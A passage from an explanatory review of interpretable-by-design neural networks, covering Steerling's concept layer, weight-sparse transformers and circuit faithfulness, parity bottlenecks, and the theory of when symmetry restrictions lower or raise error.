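Each named concept has its own direction and an activation between 0 and 1, and k is the sum of the 32 most active ones. The second part, u, is the same sum over the 128 most active of about 100,000 concepts that the model learned without names. The third part, ε, is the remainder. The final layer is linear, so any token's score splits exactly into a contribution from each concept and one from ε.

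Because ε is defined as h − k − u, the sum of k, u and ε is always h. In normal use, the concept layer therefore decomposes h exactly without acting as a bottleneck. Madsen and colleagues tried removing ε, which would have forced every prediction through the concepts, but kept it because the model lost too much capability without it. They randomly switch off parts of ε during training to discourage the model from relying on it.

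They also tried to keep other information out of the named concepts. Early in training, they often replaced the model's predicted concepts with the labelled ones, much as independent training does. They phased this out before the end, so the model finished training on its own predictions, which permits leakage. They also added a penalty to discourage overlap between k and u, but it detects only linear relationships. For example, if a number x is spread evenly between −1 and 1, the penalty would treat x and x² as unrelated, although x determines x².

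The team reports that concepts account for 87.6% of the model's token scores, but this figure combines named and unnamed concepts. It also ignores whether each contribution raises or lowers the score. If the named concepts add 5 to a score, the unnamed ones subtract 4 and ε adds 1, the concepts' share is 9 out of 10, even though the final score is 2 and ε supplied half of it.

### What the concept layer costs

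The concept layer makes up about 4% of Steerling's parameters. The table compares the model, before instruction tuning, with others of similar size, most of them from 2023 and 2024. Guide Labs took the other models' scores from published reports.

| Model | Average of seven tests | MMLU (knowledge) | GSM8K (school mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2% | 45.9% | 13.1% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3% | 48.2% | 17.4% |
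| Steerling-8B | 51.6% | 46.4% | 44.4% |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0% | 65.4% | 48.7% |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4% | 64.3% | 46.4% |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8% | 65.9% | 70.3% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3% | 63.7% | 67.5% |

Madsen and colleagues describe Steerling as within about 10% of the other models on average, although those models' developers used 2 to 16 times as much computation. Steerling trails OLMo 2 by almost 16 points, however. After instruction tuning, Steerling averaged 33.6% on a different set of six tests, while LLaMA3 scored 55.4% and LLaDA 54.7%.

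These comparisons don't isolate the concept layer's effect on performance, because the models also differ in their data and training methods. The team made a better comparison by training smaller models with and without the layer on the same data. Over a thousandfold range of computation, they found that the layer had a small, fixed effect on how performance improves with scale, with no growing penalty. The comparison is least informative at the low end of the range, where the concept layer makes up most of the model.

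### Can people correct the model through its concepts?

Guide Labs tested whether strengthening a concept makes Steerling write about it. The team added the concept's direction to the signal inside the transformer, and a language model rated the resulting text from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept and for quality. The team averaged these ratings over 72 randomly chosen concepts.

| Method | Concept | Quality | Combined (harmonic mean) |
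|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Concept named in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Steering, after main training | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Steering, after extra training | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

At first, about a third of the less common concepts never became active at any steering strength. The team thought this was because the model had not been trained with steering, so they included it in the extra training. Steering then worked about as well overall as mentioning the concept in the prompt had before.

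Making a model write about a topic is easier than making its answers correct. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) independently tested whether Steerling's answers could be made correct. They gave it 400 medical cases and asked whether each contained a hazard that required action. A physician had written 200 of the cases, and 132 of these contained a hazard. The other 200 were real, anonymised patient messages, and 12 of these contained a hazard. Three physicians decided the correct answers, and a program searched the model's replies for phrases such as "call 911".

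Steerling detected 51 of the 144 hazards and raised 78 false alarms on the 256 harmless cases. The correlation between its answers and the truth was 0.04, where 0 is chance. For each case, the researchers then used the other cases to pick the 20 concepts whose activations differed most between detected and missed hazards. They replaced those activations with fixed values and ran the model again. The table gives the results for the physician-written cases.

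| Edit | Missed hazards corrected (of 85) | Correct detections lost (of 47) |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard concepts set to 0 | 17 | 25 |
| Hazard concepts set to high values from detected hazards | 19 | 24 |
| Random concepts set to 0 | 26 | 29 |

Every edit lost a larger share of the correct detections than the share of missed ones it recovered, and editing hazard concepts worked no better than editing random ones. Basu and colleagues attribute this to the concepts having almost no effect on the output, since 99.92% of the activations were below 0.01. That is weak evidence, because the remaining 0.08% of the 33,732 concepts is about 27 per case, close to the 32 that Steerling is designed to use at a time.

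Much of the apparent effect may be sampling noise. The average activation is only about 0.0001, so setting 20 random ones to 0 should change almost nothing, yet 55 of the 132 answers changed. The team generated its baseline answers by random sampling and mentions switching to deterministic generation only for experiments on another model. If Steerling had drawn a fresh answer each time, with a one-in-three chance of reporting a hazard, it would have corrected about 28 of the missed hazards and lost about 31 of the correct detections. The random edits came close to both numbers.

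The study therefore does not support the claim that people can fix Steerling's mistakes by editing its concepts. It is only weak evidence that they could never do so, because the model could barely do the task to begin with.

The same study tested Qwen 2.5 7B, an ordinary model with no concept layer. The researchers calculated the average difference between its internal signals for detected and missed hazards, then added a large multiple of that difference to the signals as the model generated text. This corrected 19 of 79 missed hazards and lost only 4 of 65 correct detections. It was the study's best result, but it left 76% of the missed hazards uncorrected.

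Basu and colleagues also found that a simple classifier using Qwen's internal signals separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.98, although Qwen's replies caught only 45% of the hazards (73% with better phrase matching). They conclude that the internal signals contain far more information about hazards than the replies reflect. Some of the classifier's accuracy may come from the design of the dataset. Most of the hazards were in the physician-written cases and most of the harmless cases were real messages, so a classifier that recognised only the source of the text would reach an AUROC of about 0.83.

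### A strict filter without names

Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, placed a bottleneck layer before each MLP, the part of a transformer layer that processes every token separately. The bottleneck picks a few features from a very large set and passes on only their weighted sum, so the MLP cannot use anything else. These features have no names in advance, and attention still receives the unfiltered signal.

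Storing a direction for every feature would take too much memory, so the program calculates each direction from the feature's number, written in binary. Each coordinate depends on some of the binary digits, and is positive if they contain an even number of ones and negative if they contain an odd number. Feature 5, for example, is 101 in binary, so a coordinate that depends on the first and third digits is positive, and one that depends on the first and second is negative. With a suitable choice of digits, a signal of 1,024 numbers has room for about a million directions, and the cosine of the angle between any two is at most about 0.06. The directions are therefore almost perpendicular, which limits how much the features interfere with one another. This limit is guaranteed by construction, because the directions contain no trainable parameters.

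Researchers have to work out afterwards what each feature responds to. Mack and colleagues compared their parity features with those from sparse autoencoders, separate networks that split an ordinary model's signals into features after training. Automatic descriptions fitted the parity features less well, but the team had to edit fewer of them to change the model's answer in three small tasks, such as choosing the right pronoun. One would expect this advantage if the model actually computes with these features.

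With 1.3 billion parameters, the model needed 6.7 times as many training tokens as an ordinary one to reach a similar loss, and each token took 1.22 times as long, so training took about 8 times as long. With 205 million parameters, it took about 14 times as long. This still takes much less compute than removing most of a model's connections, the approach examined in the next section.

### What can an auditor verify?

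An auditor can learn the most from a small model with accurate hard concepts and independent training. If it has ten yes-or-no concepts, the species model has only 1,024 possible inputs, and the auditor can check them all. The auditor could prove, for instance, that the species model never predicts "cormorant" unless the webbed-feet concept is "yes". But the first network predicts that concept from the photograph, and the auditor can only test those predictions on examples.

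With Steerling, an auditor can calculate exactly how much each named concept added to a token's score, and how much came from unnamed parts. The calculation covers only the last step, so it doesn't explain why a concept became active, which depends on the whole transformer. Madsen and colleagues say they do not claim to make the entire model understandable. They also warn that a concept's name may be incomplete. For example, the concept named "sports" might also carry information about gender.

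This makes it especially hard to prove that a model ignores something. Suppose a hospital used Steerling for triage and had to show that it does not use a patient's race. Switching off its 38 demographic concepts would not be enough. When Basu and colleagues added racial and ethnic descriptions to the physician-written cases, the activations of hundreds of concepts differed significantly by race. The model's unnamed parts could carry the same information. The hospital would have to test the model as it would any black box, by changing the description and comparing the answers. In that comparison, Steerling detected 37% of the hazards for Hispanic patients, 45% for white patients and 48% for Black patients. Its overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups.

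## Can removing most connections make a language model readable?

The transformer beneath Steerling's concept layer is still as hard to read as any other. Some researchers have instead trained transformers in which most weights are zero, to try to make the whole calculation short enough to trace.

### Why an ordinary network is hard to read

In an ordinary (dense) network, almost every weight is nonzero, so each neuron is connected to thousands of others. Most neurons also respond to several unrelated things, and one suspected cause is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has numbers to store them in.

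Suppose a layer uses two numbers to store three concepts, with A as (1, 0), B as (−0.5, 0.87) and C as (−0.5, −0.87). A neuron that reads the first number gets 1 when A is present and −0.5 when B or C is. If it outputs zero for negative values, it detects A reliably as long as the concepts appear one at a time. But when A and B appear together, the first number falls to 0.5. All three concepts affect that number, so neither its value nor a weight attached to it has a single meaning.

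Dense networks may be less tangled than this suggests. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the MLP neurons of language models are as sparse a set of features as the set sparse autoencoders extract.

### Training with most weights at zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small transformers at OpenAI on Python code. After each training step, they kept the weights largest in magnitude in every matrix and set the rest to zero. With a budget of two nonzero weights, for example, (0.9, −0.4, 0.3, 0.05) would become (0.9, −0.4, 0, 0). A later step can make a zeroed weight nonzero again. The model starts dense, and the budget usually shrinks over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

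The training procedure enforces this budget, as it does the weight limits of Newhouse and colleagues, so neither is guaranteed by construction. Having few connections also does not guarantee that a person can understand them.

### Finding a circuit

A circuit is a part of the network that can perform one behaviour by itself. Its nodes are neurons, attention channels, and the points where a layer reads from or writes to the running signal. Its edges are the nonzero weights between these nodes. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two possible next tokens. In one, it must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it.

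To find the circuit for a task, the researchers gave every node a switch. Switching a node off, called mean ablation, freezes it at its average value over the training data, which removes any information it carried about the current input. A program then learns which switches to leave on by minimising the task loss plus a penalty for each active node. The target loss was 0.15, so the circuit typically gives the correct token a probability of about 86%.

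A circuit is sufficient if the model still performs the task when everything outside the circuit is frozen, and necessary if freezing only the circuit ruins performance. If two nodes carry the same information, either may be sufficient, but neither is necessary.

### How one model closes a string

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It works as follows:

1. The first MLP layer contains two relevant neurons. One is positive for either kind of opening quote, so it detects quotes. The other is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.
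2. A head in a later attention layer uses the detector as its key, which determines how much attention each token receives. It uses the other signal as its value, which is what each token passes on.
3. At the end of the string, the head therefore attends to the opening quote and copies its type.
4. A positive result raises the probability of a double closing quote, and a negative one that of a single quote.

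Suppose the opening quote has an attention score of 5 and 20 other tokens each have a score of 0. Attention is proportional to the exponential of the score, so the quote receives e⁵/(e⁵ + 20), or 88%, of the attention. If the quote's value is +1 for a double quote and −1 for a single one, and the other tokens' values are 0, the head outputs +0.88 or −0.88.

The two neurons and two attention channels have 41 edges in total, and this circuit uses 9 of them, so the explanation covers only what these parts do in this task. Gao and colleagues found that only some of the nodes kept the same meaning throughout the training data.

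### Using a circuit to predict a mistake

Another circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a second head checks whether the average is above a threshold. This suggests the circuit could fail on long lists, because the average falls as tokens are added. Two open brackets among 20 tokens give an average of 0.1, but among 100 tokens they give 0.02, which is less than the 0.05 from a single bracket among 20.

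Gao and colleagues therefore expected the model to make mistakes on long nested lists, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made mistakes on them too. The first result is the paper's most convincing evidence for a circuit, because the complete model failed in the way the researchers had predicted from the circuit.

The bracket circuit is also much harder to isolate. Its six channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the parts the researchers left out of their description have another 1,217. They chose three circuits that looked simple and spent about a day on each.

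### Smaller circuits and weaker models

Across the tasks, circuits in a sparse model were roughly 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with a similar pretraining loss. Gao and colleagues measure size mainly by the number of edges, which favours sparse models. If ten neurons read from ten channels, a dense model has 100 edges between them, while a sparse one might have ten.

In a replication that counted nodes instead, Drori (2026) still found an advantage for sparse models, though a less consistent one. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* describes the experiments, which used models trained on simple stories. The sparse models had smaller circuits on two pronoun tasks. On a third task, distinguishing questions from statements, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller.

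Gao and colleagues also varied the size and sparsity of their models. The table shows how each change affected capability (measured by pretraining loss) and circuit size.

| Change | Capability | Circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer nonzero weights, same total size | Worse | Smaller |
| Larger total size, same number of nonzero weights | Better | Smaller |
| Longer training | Better | Generally larger |

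Making a model sparser at a fixed size improves readability but reduces capability, while making it wider improves both. With 10,000 nonzero weights, each neuron has ten on average in a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, but only 2.5 in a 4,000 by 4,000 matrix. The wider model can still do everything the narrower one can, because it can leave the extra neurons unused.

However, the team has had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar capability, both to train and to run. Some of this extra computation is due to neurons that stop working during training, which better methods might prevent. The hardware is a more lasting obstacle, because graphics processors are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and the nonzero weights in sparse models are scattered. Gao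 and colleagues conclude that sparse models are unlikely ever to be as efficient as dense ones.

### Small circuits that misdescribe the model

Pruning searches a very large number of combinations of nodes for one that performs the task, and it may find one that the full model never uses. Suppose one node adds 2 to a score for male names and subtracts 2 for female names, while another does the reverse. The two cancel, so the full model's score does not depend on gender. If pruning removes the second node, the remaining one distinguishes male from female names perfectly.

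Drori tested this with a nonsense task. After a short sentence about a man, the correct next word was "is", and after one about a woman, it was "when". Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The sensible version of the task, where the correct words were "he" and "she", needed about ten nodes.

Real tasks also produced misleading circuits. In one task, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to refer to the first of two people. All the examples used for pruning named one man and one woman, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the opposite of the second person's gender. Drori pruned the model 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of these circuits failed completely when both people had the same gender. The full model gave the correct word an average probability of 81% in such cases, so it must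 have been using a different method from the circuits that failed.

These results do not show that the quotation-mark circuit is wrong. Drori set the inactive nodes to zero rather than to their averages because this gave smaller circuits, and he later suspected that averages would have been more faithful. He also blames the pruning method and draws no conclusion about sparse training itself. But a circuit's success on the examples used for pruning is not enough to show that it is faithful. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits do not meet the standard of causal scrubbing, a stricter test in which the irrelevant nodes can take any value they take on ordinary text.

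### Can a single weight be explained?

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) study individual weights without choosing a task. They set one weight to zero, find the places in a large body of text where the model's predictions change most, and show those places to a language model, which writes up to 100 short Python functions, each describing when the weight matters. For one weight in the model from Gao and colleagues, the best function checks whether the current word is "import" or "from".

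The score comes from running the sparse model again. Suppose that removing a weight everywhere raises the loss by 0.0010. If the weight stays active only where the function is true, the loss rises by 0.0002, so the function recovers 80% of the effect. If the weight stays active only where the function is false, the loss rises by 0.0009, which recovers 10%. The score is the smaller of 0.8 and 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, which is 0.8. A weight passes if its score is at least 0.75 and the function is true for no more than half of the text. A function that picks places at random can score at most about 0.5.

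The table gives the share of sampled nonzero weights that passed. The strict test requires a reliably high average over ten new samples of text.

| Model | Text used to write the function | New text | Strict test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

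Drori's two models give the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and training data. The model from Gao and colleagues was trained on Python, whose rigid syntax may be easier to describe than Pythia's varied training text. An earlier version of the study, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* (2026), reported 17 to 35% for sparse models and 5 to 9% for dense ones, which matches the more lenient test on new text.

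The language model proposes explanations but does not grade them, so this test is more objective than one that relies on a language model's ratings. The pass rates still depend partly on how good its proposals are. Replacing it with another model changed them by up to about 30 percentage points, although the sparse models always scored higher.

A weight's score also depends on the kind of function allowed. One weight in the quotation-mark circuit scored −0.98 when the functions could use only the current token, and 0.83 when they could also look back over eight tokens. Better explanations might raise the pass rates. But at present, at least 85% of the nonzero weights in these sparse models fail the strict test, and a pass shows only when a weight matters, not what it computes.

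### Bridges to a dense model

Because sparse models are inefficient, OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) proposes extracting sparse circuits from existing dense models. Gao and colleagues tried this by training a sparse model alongside an already trained dense one, with a bridge before each attention and MLP layer. In each bridge, an encoder converts the dense model's signals into the sparse model's, and a decoder converts them back.

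Training also runs mixtures of the two models, such as dense layers followed by sparse ones, and rewards each mixture for matching the dense model's output. Four-layer models have eight sublayers each, so a pair has 256 possible mixtures. Training covers only those that switch between the models once, of which there are fewer than 20.

The researchers then changed one channel in the sparse model so that a double quote looked like a single one, and passed the change through the bridge. The dense model's probability of writing a single closing quote rose steeply. In a second test, a similar change made the dense model more likely to write a colon after "return True", as if the line had begun with "while". This effect was weaker. Gao and colleagues describe both results as preliminary.

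An auditor would need much more evidence to draw conclusions about the dense model. The quotation-mark test shows that the dense model responds to the translated signal, but it might normally rely on another one. The auditor would also have to show that removing the translated signal from the dense model makes the behaviour fail, and that removing a random signal of the same size does not. The circuit must also be faithful to the sparse model, or the bridge will translate an incorrect explanation to the dense model.

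The two models must also agree on the cases the audit covers. A sparse model that matched the dense one on 99.9% of tokens could still differ from it in every instance of a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 tokens. Bridges also lose some information, so the auditor would need to check that the lost part does not drive the behaviour. Gao and colleagues suggest training bridged models on narrow subjects such as deception. If such a model had no circuit for deception, that would be weak evidence about the dense model, since the sparse one might be too weak to deceive.

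### Splitting the dense model's own weights

In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) approximate a dense weight matrix W by the product AB of two sparse matrices, without using a second model. Each column of A and the matching row of B form a unit that reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. They can then find circuits by switching these units on and off.

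Replacing all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, with sparse ones gave a loss of 3.90. Retraining the nonzero values lowered it to 3.44. A sparse model trained from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights, about 27 million, reached 3.45 but used 2.9 billion tokens instead of 21 million. On two of four tasks, the circuits from the two methods were broadly comparable. On the other two, freezing the circuits of the model trained from scratch barely hurt its performance, so those circuits failed the test of necessity.

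This is weak evidence against the original method, because about a third of the weights in that model were nonzero, far more than in the sparsest models of Gao and colleagues. Yan and colleagues also selected nodes by their estimated effect, which Gao and colleagues had found to give much larger circuits than learned switches. The new method takes much less compute, and Yan and colleagues have applied it to one matrix in a 27-billion-parameter model. But they score each circuit against the factorised model, so an auditor would still have to show that the original model computes its answers in the same way.

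## Why does restricting a model sometimes lower its error and sometimes raise it?

The restrictions described so far have affected accuracy very differently. Forbidding certain output regions cut HardNet's error by more than 90%, additive curves predicted slightly less accurately than XGBoost, and conserving water in every cell put clouds at the wrong heights. Whether a restriction helps depends on how far it is from the truth, how noisy the data are and how many examples there are. For simple models, a short formula combines these three factors.

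### No free lunch

No-free-lunch theorems state that no learning algorithm is best for every problem. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) gives a version for classification. If there are K possible labels and every way of labelling the inputs is equally likely, any algorithm has an expected error of (K − 1)/K on unseen inputs, which is no better than guessing.

Three unseen inputs can be labelled "yes" or "no" in eight ways. Across those eight cases, the prediction "yes, yes, yes" gets 12 of the 24 labels right, and so does every other prediction. If all eight cases are equally likely given the training examples, every prediction therefore has the same expected error, and a structural prior that lowers error in some cases must raise it in others.

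The weak point of the no free lunch theorem is its assumption that all labellings are equally likely. The Kolmogorov complexity of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. There are far fewer short programs than long sequences, so fewer than one sequence in 500 has a program at least ten bits shorter than the sequence. A typical labelling in the theorem is therefore random noise with no pattern to learn. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (2023) argues that the theorem's practical relevance depends on which problems occur, and that a preference for simple labellings is enough to learn simple data.

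This supports Wilson's case for flexible models with a soft preference for simplicity, since the theorem doesn't show that each task needs its own architecture. However, a model with only this general preference may need many more examples than one with a restriction that suits the task.

### An error formula from two scales

A laboratory has two scales of the same make. One reads 1.0 gram too high on average and the other 1.2 grams too high. Each reading also has random noise with a standard deviation of 1 gram. The laboratory takes n readings on each scale to estimate the two offsets.

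If it averages each scale's readings separately, each estimate has an expected squared error of 1/n, so the total is 2/n. If it assumes that the offsets are equal, it averages all 2n readings into one estimate. That estimate centres on 1.1, which is off by 0.1 for each scale, so the false assumption adds 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02 to the total expected squared error. The noise adds 1/(2n) for each scale, or 1/n in total.

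Separate offsets: 2/n
Equal offsets: 0.02 + 1/n

With 10 readings per scale, the total error is 0.2 if the offsets are estimated separately and 0.12 if they are assumed equal. With 200 readings per scale, the errors are 0.01 and 0.025, respectively. The two methods have the same error at 50 readings per scale. With fewer readings than that, assuming equal offsets lowers the error, even though the assumption is just as false as it is with more data.

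The same calculation works for larger linear models. Suppose the inputs are independent and each has a variance of 1. The expected error, beyond the noise that no model could predict, is approximately

δ² + σ²p/n

δ is the distance from the true function to the nearest function the model can express, σ² is the noise variance, p is the number of free parameters and n is the number of examples. The first term is the approximation error. The second is the estimation error, to which each free parameter adds σ²/n. The two terms add like the squared sides of a right-angled triangle because the difference between the true function and the nearest expressible one is perpendicular to every change that adjusting the parameters can produce.

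Removing m parameters from a model that could otherwise express the truth therefore lowers the error only if n is less than σ²m/δ². This formula is a leading-order approximation, which leaves out terms that become negligible as n grows.

### A symmetry that almost holds

In *The Symmetry Budget*, Mohammad, Hasan and colleagues (2026) study a layer that turns 12 numbers arranged in a circle, such as average sales for each month of the year, into 12 others. A dense layer has a separate weight for each of the 144 pairs of input and output months. A fully symmetric layer is equivariant to shifts around the circle, so each weight depends only on the number of months counted forward from the input to the output, which leaves 12 parameters.

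Suppose the true layer has a symmetric part of size 1 and an asymmetric part of size 0.1, where size means the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The symmetric layer then has δ = 0.1, and the dense layer has δ = 0. If σ = 0.5, the formula gives an error of 0.01 + 3/n for the symmetric layer and 36/n for the dense layer.

| Training examples | Symmetric layer (12 parameters) | Dense layer (144 parameters) |
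|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.016 | 0.072 |
| 3,300 | 0.0109 | 0.0109 |
| 10,000 | 0.0103 | 0.0036 |

In simulations, the dense layer overtook the symmetric one at about 3,357 examples, close to the predicted 3,300. Doubling the misfit to δ = 0.2 should divide the predicted number by four, to 825. The simulations gave 926.

The formula is less accurate for large misfits, where the crossing comes early. For δ = 0.8, it predicts 52 examples, but the simulations gave 70. The difference probably arises because the dense layer's exact error is 36/(n − 13), which is well above 36/n when n is small. Mohammad and colleagues instead attribute it to an interaction between the misfit and the random sample, but that interaction would raise the symmetric layer's error and make the crossing come earlier than predicted.

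They also trained small nonlinear networks on a target with an asymmetric part of size 0.4. The symmetric network had lower error with 800 examples (0.024 against 0.032) but higher error with 3,200 (0.023 against 0.011). This shows only that the crossing can occur in a nonlinear model. Nobody has yet used the formula to predict a crossing for real photographs or molecules, because δ is hard to measure when the true function is unknown.

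### When half a symmetry is no compromise

A designer who doubts a symmetry might enforce only part of it. A layer equivariant only to shifts of six months has 72 parameters. Layers for shifts of four, three and two months have 48, 36 and 24.

Enforcing the six-month symmetry removes 72 of the 132 parameters that full symmetry would remove, or 55%. If the asymmetric part of the true layer is random, it spreads evenly over everything that full symmetry rules out, so the six-month symmetry also introduces 55% of full symmetry's squared misfit on average. The other partial symmetries have the same problem, since each one's share of the misfit matches its share of the parameters removed.

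A graph of the error against the number of parameters is therefore a straight line, so the error is lowest at one end. With 2,000 examples, the errors are 0.0115 for full symmetry, 0.0145 for the six-month symmetry and 0.018 for the dense layer. With 5,000 examples, they are 0.0106, 0.0091 and 0.0072. In all 60 combinations of misfit and sample size that Mohammad and colleagues simulated, either the fully symmetric layer or the dense layer had the lowest error.

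The more exact version of their formula contains a small correction proportional to u(1 − u), where u is 1/12 for full symmetry and 1 for the dense layer. This correction is concave, with a value of 0 at u = 0 and u = 1 and a peak halfway between them. Adding a concave function to a straight line cannot create a low point between the ends, so the preprint correctly concludes that the minimum is at one end. Its appendices correctly call the correction concave, but its main text calls it convex and claims that a convex function on a finite set of points is lowest at one end. That claim is false, since (u − ½)² is convex and lowest in the middle.

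The argument depends only on the number of parameters, so to leading order it should apply to any linear restriction that a designer can impose in stages, as long as the misfit has no preferred direction. The same counting seems to work for symmetries in which the order of the operations matters, although Mohammad and colleagues suggest that the argument can fail there.

Partial symmetry can work best when the misfit has a pattern. Suppose sales also follow a quarterly cycle, so the true layer has a further part of size 0.35 that respects only three-month shifts, and a part of size 0.08 that respects no shifts.

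| Layer | Parameters | Squared misfit | Best when n is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full symmetry | 12 | 0.1289 | Below about 49 |
| Shifts of three months | 36 | 0.0064 | About 49 to 4,200 |
| Dense | 144 | 0 | Above about 4,200 |

The preprint's general formula for these misfits lists its cases in the wrong order, giving full symmetry no misfit and the least symmetric layers the largest, but the measured values are in the correct order. The preprint also states the predicted range for the middle layer as 80 to 2,500, but its formula gives the range in the table. The simulations agree with the table. Full symmetry was best up to about 50 examples, the three-month symmetry from 80 to 2,500, and the dense layer from about 5,000.

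A designer should therefore look for a smaller symmetry that nearly holds, such as the quarterly one, rather than weaken a doubtful symmetry by an arbitrary amount.

### When the symmetry is true

If a symmetry holds exactly and the network can approximate every function that has it, δ is zero and the restriction only lowers the estimation error. *On Uncertainty Calibration for Equivariant Functions* (2025) notes that several universality results support the second condition for equivariant models.

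Elesedy and Zaidi (2021) prove this benefit in *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models* by splitting functions into symmetric and antisymmetric parts. Suppose a model's output should stay the same when x changes sign, but the trained model computes x² + 0.3x. Averaging the model's outputs at x and −x keeps the symmetric part, x², and removes the antisymmetric part, 0.3x.

If x and −x are equally likely, the symmetric and antisymmetric parts of a model contribute separately to its mean squared error. When the true function is symmetric, averaging the model's predictions at x and −x therefore removes exactly the error that came from the antisymmetric part. For example, if the true function is x², the model is x² + 0.3x and x has a variance of 1, averaging reduces the error from 0.09 to 0. This works for neural networks as well as linear models. Averaging over a true symmetry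 never raises the error, but it lowers it only if the trained model had an antisymmetric part.

Elesedy and Zaidi's main theorem shows that, on average, an ordinary linear fit does have one. It assumes that the true function is linear and equivariant, that the inputs are independent and normally distributed, and that the symmetry's transformations preserve lengths. With d inputs, k outputs and n > d + 1 examples, averaging the fitted model over the symmetry lowers its expected error by

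σ²(dk − q)/(n − d − 1)

where q is the number of free parameters in an equivariant linear model. This is positive whenever the data are noisy and the symmetry rules anything out. For the 12-month layer, if the symmetry were exactly true, the reduction with 500 examples would be 0.25 × 132/487, or 0.068. The simpler formula gives 0.066.

Earlier theory had shown that an invariant class of models is no more complex than the unrestricted class. This can improve worst-case bounds, but it doesn't show that the restriction helps on a particular task.

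### When the symmetry is false

If the true function is x² + 0.3x, averaging a model's predictions over x and −x removes the antisymmetric part, 0.3x, so even a perfect model would have an error of 0.09 after averaging. Averaging still lowers the error if the model's estimate of the antisymmetric part is worse than setting that part to zero, as it may well be when the data are few and noisy.

A symmetry can also be true for some inputs and false for others. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance*, distinguish three cases, which they illustrate by turning handwritten digits upside down:

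- **Correct:** a 0 remains a 0.
- **Incorrect:** a 6 becomes a 9.
- **Extrinsic:** an upside-down 4 does not occur in the data, so the data neither support nor contradict the symmetry.

An invariant classifier must give the same label to every input that the symmetry connects. It makes the fewest errors by choosing the most probable label in each connected group, but it still misclassifies the inputs in that group that have other labels. Suppose 10% of the images are sixes, 10% are nines, and every six turned upside down is exactly as likely as the nine it resembles. A classifier invariant to this rotation must misclassify at least 10% of all images. Wang and colleagues prove that this lower bound holds even for an arbitrarily expressive invariant network. They also prove a similar bound for numerical predictions, based on how much the true function varies within each connected group.

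An incorrect symmetry necessarily limits the best accuracy a model can reach, but the 12-month example shows that a slightly incorrect one can lower the error when there are few training examples. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry* (2022) therefore overstates the harm when it calls an incorrect symmetry "necessarily detrimental to learning".

The same paper suggests that an extrinsic symmetry may help, while Wang and colleagues show that it can also do harm. Suppose the label is "no" for inputs between −2 and −1 and "yes" for inputs between 0 and 1 or between 2 and 3, and no other inputs occur. A single threshold at zero separates the labels. No input's mirror image occurs in the data, so the symmetry between x and −x is extrinsic. But a model with this symmetry can use only the absolute value of x. As that value increases, the labels change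 from "yes" to "no" and back to "yes", so the model needs two thresholds instead of one.

Symmetries can also hold only for small transformations. Turning a 6 by 20 degrees leaves it a 6, but nine such turns make it a 9. A group must include every combination of its members, so rotations of up to 20 degrees don't form one. *Approximation-Generalization Trade-offs under (Approximate) Group Equivariance* (2023) proves error bounds that cover sets of transformations like this, with exact symmetry as a special case. These bounds show how the benefit of restricting a model depends on which transformations nearly preserve the true function, but they don't give the exact sample size at which a designer should drop the restriction.

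### Testing a misaligned symmetry

An equivariant model might beat an ordinary one simply because any restriction of similar strength helps. Adly (2026), in *Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate*, tested this with an artificial task. Each input is a point in a flat ring, and its label depends on whether it lies on one of n evenly spaced petals. The labels stay the same when the ring turns by 360/n degrees. Adly compared five families of models, all built on the same network of 1,185 parameters:

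- **Correct symmetry:** the model averages the network's outputs for n rotated copies of the input.
- **Misaligned symmetry:** the model does the same, but with each rotation only 0.7 times the correct angle.
- **Augmentation:** training uses the correctly rotated copies, but the finished model sees each input only once.
- **Weight decay:** a penalty keeps the weights small.
- **No restriction.**

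The table shows the smallest training set with which at least three of five runs reached 80% accuracy. "Failed" means that 6,400 examples were not enough.

| Petals | Correct symmetry | No restriction | Weight decay | Misaligned symmetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 800 |
| 4 | 50 | 200 | 200 | 800 |
| 6 | 100 | 800 | 800 | 3,200 |
| 8 | 200 | 1,600 | Failed | 6,400 |
| 12 | 400 | 6,400 | Failed | Failed |

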